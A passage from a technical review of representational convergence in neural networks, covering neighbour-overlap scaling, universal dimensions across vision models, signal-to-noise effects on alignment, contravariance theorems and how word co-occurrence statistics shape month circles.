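The neighbour overlap also depends on the number of pictures. In a larger collection, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on large collections unless the number of neighbours grows too. When Shi and colleagues went from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, so on the largest collection the two lists of ten shared on average less than a tenth of a neighbour. The overlap there was still about 14 times chance level, compared with 2.3 times on the smallest collection.

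The overlap fell more slowly between pairs of vision models. Between copies of the language model Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, it hardly fell. Networks that differ only in their random seed can therefore agree on fine distinctions, while a vision model and a language model mostly agree on coarse ones. The seed comparison is closest to what the smooth-map theory is meant to explain, but it does not show that small initial weights caused the agreement.

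Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they have captured reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, because without one, researchers could mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation.

### What vision models share

Comparisons within vision avoid the problem of different inputs. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, cite an audit by Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), *Bridging critical gaps in convergent learning*, as evidence that corresponding layers of vision networks match even under strict measures. These measures included rotations and one-to-one matching of units, which scored above chance. In vision transformers, however, the audit did not find matching individual coordinates.

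Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined what models' representations have in common. They recorded how the second-to-last layer of 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, represented 22,248 photographs. For each model, they computed how similar the representations of every pair of photographs were and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more, which might be high for animals or for red objects. They then matched each model's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model.

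A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its counterparts, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. Scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so the highest score was 64% of the practical maximum. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of this range, so training produced most of the agreement that Mahner and colleagues measured. These controls matter because untrained networks of the same design can have nearly the same distances between inputs.

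When people looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension, they found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning. The two-point formula has trouble explaining these groupings because, if the targets are separate labels, as with the MNIST digits, it can only use pixel distances to place a dog nearer to a cat than to a truck. Raw pixels scored near the floor, so pixel distances alone are unlikely to produce the groupings.

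The agreement is also only partial. Mahner and colleagues found that model-specific dimensions contributed as much as universal ones to a model's pattern of similarities. Architecture, objective, training data, size and performance did not explain which models had more universal dimensions. They did not compare initial weight scale, and all but one of the models were trained on large image datasets, which may have much in common even when they differ.

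### Agreement without good predictions

Similar representations are not necessarily good ones. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) studies this in a linear network with one hidden layer, where the answer can be calculated. The target is a fixed linear function of d input numbers plus random noise. Two networks, both starting from small weights, learn from separate sets of n examples. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the variance of the true function's weights with that of the noise, and α = n/d is the number of training examples per input number.

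With a single output and small initial weights, each network's hidden vectors lie on a line, so it has learned just one direction in the input space. The correlation ρ between the two networks' directions determines how well neighbours in one network predict neighbours in the other. Umar and Laio derived

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1,

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

The correlation falls to zero at α = 1, where the network can only just fit its training data. Fitting every noisy example there requires very large weights in some directions, and these weights depend on the noise in each training set. The table gives ρ and the test error, which is calculated from their formula and divided by the error of always predicting zero.

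| Examples per input number (α) | ρ, SNR = 1 | Relative test error, SNR = 1 | ρ, SNR = 5 | Relative test error, SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 5.05 | 0.30 | 1.75 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 5.50 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

Agreement and accuracy usually rise together here, but not always. With α = 2 and an SNR of 1, the two networks have a correlation of 0.50, although they predict no better than a network that always outputs zero. With α = 0.5 and an SNR of 5, the networks predict better but agree less.

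Umar and Laio argue for this separation somewhat differently. With many examples, networks with a higher SNR agreed more but had the same test error, and with few examples their error was higher than that of networks with a lower SNR. This is partly because a stronger signal with the same noise makes the targets larger, so the errors can be larger too. Relative to the size of the targets, a higher SNR always reduces the error in this model.

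The same pattern appeared in ReLU networks, though agreement did not fall to zero. Umar and Laio also trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with some labels replaced at random. The pairs agreed less when more labels were wrong, and least when the networks could only just fit their training images, or were close to that point.

These results give a second reason to distinguish agreement from the avoidance of overfitting. The linear theory assumes small initial weights, but the two networks can still overfit badly and disagree because their training sets contain different noise. If both had trained on the same noisy examples from vanishingly small weights, they would have learned the same direction and agreed perfectly, even near α = 1, where their predictions are worst. Agreement between networks trained on the same data, which is the subject of Van Rossem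 and Saxe's theory, therefore cannot show that small weights prevented overfitting. Umar and Laio did not vary the initial weight scale, and the networks in each of their CIFAR-10 pairs started from the same weights.

### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

Yamins and Nayebi argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so any two successful networks should be alike. They call this contravariance and prove a version of it for networks with ReLU or softplus units. Their explanation of agreement does not depend on how training starts.

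They distinguish two kinds of match, both measured on units' values before the activation function. In a weak match, an affine map takes one network's layer exactly onto the other's without losing information. In a strong match, each unit has its own counterpart in the other network, up to a change of scale.

Their first theorem is that weak matches at two neighbouring layers imply a strong match at the earlier one, at least for the units the task needs. Suppose the two units of network A receive x₁ and x₂, while those of network B receive (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Before the activation function, a reflection turns one layer into the other. But ReLU bends A's activations where x₁ or x₂ is zero, and B's where x₁ = ±x₂. An affine map cannot move a bend, so if both networks use these bends, their next layers can't match.

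The theorem measures a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a layer whose bends a network must use to reach a given loss. If network A has d units in that layer, the share of its units with a counterpart in B is at least

m/d.

For example, if a task needs 600 of 1,000 units, at least 60% of the 1,000 must match. For an easy task that needs only ten, the theorem guarantees that at least 1% match.

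This theorem assumes that neighbouring layers already match. The second theorem removes most of that assumption. If two networks of the same depth match weakly at the last layer, and all the layers before it are minimal, then those earlier layers match strongly. A layer is minimal, roughly, when no two of its units are redundant, so each unit's contribution can be distinguished from the others. The proof works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. The result holds except on a set of weights that has zero volume in the space of possible weights.

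Some evidence supports this theory. Yamins and Nayebi cite measurements on image classifiers similar to AlexNet, trained from different seeds. Affine maps matched the networks' layers closely before each activation function, much less closely after it, and closely again before the next one. The theory explains why the match gets worse after the activation function, and why the representations must become similar again for the networks to produce the same output. It also offers an explanation for the negative result on vision transformers, because it predicts that units match inside the attention and fully connected steps but not in the vectors that carry information between them, which the audit measured. Yamins and Nayebi also cite Huang and colleagues' finding that the recurrent networks they trained had more similar dynamics on harder tasks.

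These conditions are hard to meet, though. Two classifiers can choose the same labels but give them different scores, so equal accuracy does not guarantee a weak match at the output. If the output match is only approximate, the guarantee weakens with each layer further back. For example, if each layer can triple a mismatch, the squared error can grow by a factor of 6,561 over four layers. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for real networks or measured how close such networks are to minimal. They argue that steady gains from larger models suggest the extra units are useful, which is plausible but indirect evidence.

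Training might also favour the exceptions, as they acknowledge, and small initial weights are one reason to take this seriously. In the transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained from small weights, the incoming weights of many units pointed in only a few directions. Minimality excludes such near-copies. One could remove them and apply the theorem to the smaller network, but they still affect the distances between hidden vectors in the original network.

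The main difference from the smooth-map theory is that contravariance guarantees only that one network's layer can predict another's, while van Rossem and Saxe predict the distances between representations. Layers that predict each other can have different distances, because an affine map can stretch one direction and shrink another, and even a strong match allows a different scale for each ReLU unit. Yamins and Nayebi show that when two networks contain different numbers of copies of the same unit, their distances can differ arbitrarily, although the underlying units match. Contravariance also doesn't cover agreement between vision and language models, because it concerns two solutions to the same task.

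### Patterns that come from the data

Models trained on different tasks may agree because their data contain the same patterns. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and the inputs, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement. The most precise example is the circle in which many language models arrange the months of the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive this circle from how often pairs of words appear near each other (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026).

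Their theory starts with word embedding models such as Word2Vec, which learn only from these frequencies. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear together, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of each word. The models approximately learn the strongest patterns in the matrix

M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

which is positive for words that appear together more often than chance. For months, the entries depend mostly on the time between them. January and February are related in about the same way as June and July.

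Four seasons are enough to see why this gives a circle. Suppose the entry is 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The strongest pattern (the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 5) has the same value for every season, so it does not separate them. The next two patterns both have eigenvalue 3. One is 1 for spring and −1 for autumn, and the other is 1 for summer and −1 for winter. Using these two as coordinates puts the seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which lie on a circle in calendar order. With more words, the patterns become sines and cosines. The slowest wave is the strongest and gives the circle, while faster waves add ripples.

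Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden layers of large language models. Historical years, which do not repeat, formed an open curve, and US states were arranged roughly as on a map. These shapes require only that the models learn the same word statistics, which explains why models with quite different designs could form the same shape.

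The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month-to-month entry from the matrix, and the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May, which has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and so many words share this pattern that removing 144 entries hardly weakens it. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not.

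The proof covers word embeddings, not large language models, whose representations also depend on context. In a prompt that made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain. The proof is also about a few well-chosen families of words, so two models with matching circles for months may still differ in other ways.

This account overlaps with the smooth-map theory. In Karkada and colleagues' formula, the size of each pattern in the embeddings is the square root of its strength in M. Similarly, each layer of a balanced two-layer linear network carries the square root of each mode's strength. The data determine which patterns exist and how strong they are, but something else must ensure that two networks give them the same relative sizes. In linear networks, small initial weights, weight decay or gradient noise can do this.

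### What would tell the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when one changes the initial weights, the data or the task.

| Change | Smooth-map theory | Hard tasks | Structure in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller initial weights, same data and task | Distances depend less on the random start, so they agree more | No change, if the solutions remain equally minimal | Little change, once the models have learned the main patterns |
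| Different patterns in the data, equally hard task | Distances follow the new gaps between inputs and between targets | Networks still match up to an affine map | Both models' geometry follows the new patterns |
| Harder task, same inputs | Distances follow the new targets, with no general rise in agreement | More units match | Little change, unless the new targets add or remove patterns |

The existing evidence does not separate these explanations well. Deleting the month-to-month entries changed the data, but the smooth-map theory could also predict that the circle would survive, because January and February still share most of their relations to other words. Recurrent networks are more similar on harder tasks, which favours contravariance, but this similarity concerns dynamics, not distances. Mahner and colleagues found that performance did not explain universality. This is some evidence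 against a simple link between better solutions and more agreement, though accuracy is only a rough guide to how hard a model's training task was.

Varying the initial weight scale would best test the smooth-map theory. Gröger et al. and Mahner et al. compared models that others had already trained, so they could not vary it. Zhang et al. and Hang et al. did vary it in language models, but they reported benefits in prediction and reasoning, not in agreement between separately trained models. One could test the theory directly by training several copies of a large model at each of several initial scales, with the same data and training settings, and comparing their distances on new inputs.

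Shi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind. In linear autoencoders trained on at least 4,096 examples, small initial weights made the distances agree reliably between runs. With larger initial weights and no regularisation, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met the same standard. They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a much larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and varied the scale of the initial weights only in the last two layers, which were linear. They predicted that small initial weights would again make the distances agree reliably, but this did not happen under ordinary training with momentum. Weight decay did produce agreement, in all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images.

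When those two layers instead followed gradient flow, small initial weights made the distances agree reliably with 250,000 images but not with 25,000. So the scale of the initial weights can still affect agreement in a nonlinear image classifier, but the optimiser and the amount of data can matter as much. Even without weight decay, all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images agreed on which inputs were neighbours. This makes agreement about neighbours a poor test of the smooth-map theory, because it can occur whether or not the initial weights were small enough to make the distances agree.
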